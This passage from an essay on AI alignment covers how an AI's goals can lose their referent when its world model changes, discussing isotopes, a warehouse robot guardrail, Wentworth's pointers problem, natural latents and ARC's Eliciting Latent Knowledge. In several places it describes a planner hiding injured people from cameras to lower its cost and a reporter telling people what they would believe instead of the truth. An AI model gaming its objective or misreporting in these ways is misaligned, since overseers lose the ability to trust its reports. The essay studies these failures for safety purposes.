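- Allow only models in a form that a goal can refer to, such as networks of causes and effects. Reserving a coordinate of the embedding for the distance to people is a modest version.
- Define diamond as the cause of certain labelled pictures. But the light, the stone and the geological pressure that formed it are all causes of the picture. Image labels leave the same kind of gap, since a readout may track the orange vest instead of the person wearing it.
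- Have the AI ask its programmers when it is unsure. This fails if the AI has also lost track of what a programmer is, but engineers who test each encoder before installing it don't depend on the AI to find them.

The page also says that nobody had proposed a candidate formula for rebinding a goal to a changed model. That seems to overlook de Blanc's formula, which is a candidate, though only for tiny models. Fitted maps and refitted readouts can repair probes on language models, but only where the old concept still exists in the new representation.

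### Concepts that split

Some concepts no longer exist in the new representation, at least not as one thing. Pärnpuu argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. The easiest cases have a bridge law, a rule that links a term in one theory to a term in another, as temperature is linked to the motion of molecules. In harder cases, one category corresponds to several at another level, as quite different brain states can all be pain. In the hardest cases, the categories of the two models don't correspond.

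Diamond is a good test of the middle group. Suppose an agent learned chemistry without nuclear physics and values each carbon atom bound to four others. Then it learns that carbon comes in isotopes, which have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. About 98.9 per cent of natural carbon is C-12, with six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is C-13, with seven. (The tutorial uses C-14, which it calls the second most common form, but C-14 is extremely rare.) The agent can now read its old goal in two ways:

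- Carbon is any nucleus with six protons. In a piece of natural diamond with a million carbon atoms, ignoring the surface, all million count.
- Carbon is a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. An atom then counts only if it and its four neighbours are all C-12. The chance of that is $0.989^5$, or 94.6 per cent, so about 946,000 atoms count.

Each reading agrees with everything the programmers could have checked before they knew about isotopes. On natural diamonds, the scores differ by only about 5 per cent, but an agent that maximised the second score would sort isotopes before making any diamond and would see no value in a diamond made of C-13. De Blanc's method would probably treat both isotopes as carbon, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. That answer is reasonable, but it comes from the method's criterion rather than from the goal.

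Few people care about isotopes, but Yudkowsky argues that people face the same question about chimpanzees. The category "person" is easy to apply if the world contains only people and things like rocks. Once people learn that minds depend on brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. More facts about chimpanzees don't settle this, because it is a question about values.

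A warehouse guardrail could run into it too. Suppose that the old encoder has one coordinate for people, which is 1 for a person and 0 for a pallet. The new encoder has learned to separate two properties that always went together in the old recordings, having a human shape and being alive. Engineers fit a map from the new embedding to the old coordinate. Three possible maps fit the old recordings perfectly:

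| Object | Human shape | Alive | Map uses shape | Map uses life | Map averages both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pallet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop mannequin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guard dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The maps give the same values for people and pallets but different values for the dog. If the guardrail multiplies its cost by the dog's value, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second, 2 metres from the dog, has a cost of 0, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the map. A fit with a penalty on large weights would come out close to the average, so the robot would treat the dog as half a person. That value would come from the penalty, not from anyone's decision about how much dogs matter.

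De Blanc's criterion would classify things partly by how they behave, but similar motion is a poor guide to what a safety rule should protect. Judging by motion would group the dog with people and the mannequin with pallets, which seems sensible. But it would also group a driverless forklift with people and a worker who has fainted with pallets.

Learned representations contain distinctions that their labels lack. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes classifiers that were given only yes-or-no training labels and had to sort examples into finer subclasses of their own. With the language encoders BERT and ELMo, some of these subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as large and small numbers, were missing from the human labels.

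Armstrong, whose ranking Pärnpuu reproduces, works on "concept extrapolation", the problem of extending a concept to situations unlike those in which an AI learned it. In episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022), he placed this problem at the very centre of AI alignment, because an AI's model of the world changes as it becomes more capable. He also said it can be really unclear what to do when the change of ontology is extreme.

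### Goals about things nobody can see

In *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 LessWrong post, the AI researcher John Wentworth traces such difficulties to the inputs of human values. He argues that people care about latent variables, which they infer but don't observe directly. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out whether this is so. The wish is about the friend, not about evidence of how the friend is doing, but the idea of the friend is part of the wisher's model of the world. The pointers problem is to specify which things in the world, or in another agent's model, such variables correspond to.

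Some concepts in a goal correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI whose better world model contains no ghosts can't look up whether they are happy, and there is no agreed way to translate the wish. Pärnpuu describes a similar case, in which an agent has to locate someone's sister and learns that there is no sister. In an embedding, the failure would again be silent. A readout trained on labels for a property that doesn't exist would learn whatever the labellers had responded to and keep returning scores for it.

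Labels made from pictures cause problems even when the property they describe is real. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice killings that no picture shows. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. A cost trained on labels for distress has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its labels cover only distress that a camera recorded and a labeller recognised, so a planner could lower the cost by keeping injured people out of view.

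For a cost on embeddings, more accurate labels therefore solve only part of the problem. The designers also have to make sure the readout tracks the person's condition and not the labeller's opinion of the video. People still treat the problem as open, and in August 2026 a LessWrong post on open problems in AI alignment linked to Wentworth's post.

### Concepts that every good model contains

Wentworth later gave a partial answer, a condition under which one model's concept must also be present in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

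- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature is an example. If a gas is at equilibrium, measuring one portion gives almost exactly the temperature of a separate portion. Once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

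They prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses to explain the connection between the observations, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Intuitively, both observations reveal a natural latent, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variables must account for everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, or $X_2$, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

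Part of the proof applies directly to guardrails. It shows that a variable that meets only the redundancy condition is a function of any variable that meets the mediation condition. Suppose a warehouse robot's front camera and a ceiling camera each show how far the robot is from the nearest person. The distance then meets the redundancy condition, so a retrained embedding that accounts for everything the two views have in common must contain the distance, even if nobody mentioned distance during training.

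The theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result unless the coin is almost fair, so one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits, twice the error. The guarantee is similarly strong for a fact that a camera shows clearly. But suppose that a face and a voice each leave half a bit of uncertainty about whether someone is distressed. Doubling this gives 1 bit, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

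The mediation condition is also hard for a JEPA to meet, because a JEPA can drop information that is present in both observations. The maze embedding of Mootz and colleagues left out the block and so failed the condition, since one image would still have helped to predict the block's position in the next. Engineers could check a new encoder without labels by testing whether one camera's view still improves predictions of the other's once the embedding is known.

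Passing would show that the embedding contains the distance but not where, so engineers would still need labels or a fitted map to find it. A natural latent also doesn't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the observations share. Their theory is about concepts that models have in common, so it doesn't help with the guard dog, where both encoders may represent the animal perfectly well and what's missing is a decision.

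### Asking the model what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, approached the problem from the other side in its December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. ARC assumes that a model already represents the fact in question and asks how to train a second network, the reporter, to state it truthfully. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through cameras. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The model may have predicted the theft, while people looking at the screen believe the diamond is safe.

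People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. One reporter that fits all of these cases, the direct translator, looks up in the model whether the diamond is there. Another works out what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two give the same answers on the training data but opposite answers after the theft. A readout trained on human labels is a reporter in this sense. If people labelled spills by looking at images, the readout might have learned to recognise either spills or images that a person would call a spill. In the second case, a planner searching for low-cost plans could find one where the bag hides the sweets.

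Choosing the simplest reporter that fits the answers could rule out the direct translator, according to a commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum post. Translating a very large model correctly into human terms may be complicated, while guessing what a person would say may be easier.

The same discussion raises a more basic doubt about whether a finite set of answers can determine the translation. If the answers cover only objective questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, but extending them to strange new situations requires knowing what people value, then a method that got every new case right would need information about those values that the answers don't contain. One response was that this information comes from assuming that there is a true boundary between yes and no. But a method that can decline to answer ambiguous cases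 doesn't need to know where the boundary lies in every case.

Declining is also an option for guardrails. Engineers could keep all the maps that fit the old labels, as in the case of the dog, and have the robot slow down whenever any of them returns a high number. It would then slow down for dogs and mannequins until someone decided how to treat each. This takes extra time, and it works only for differences that the maps can express. If every map tracks the same labeller's opinion instead of the fact, they will all indicate that the diamond is still in the vault, even if it is gone.
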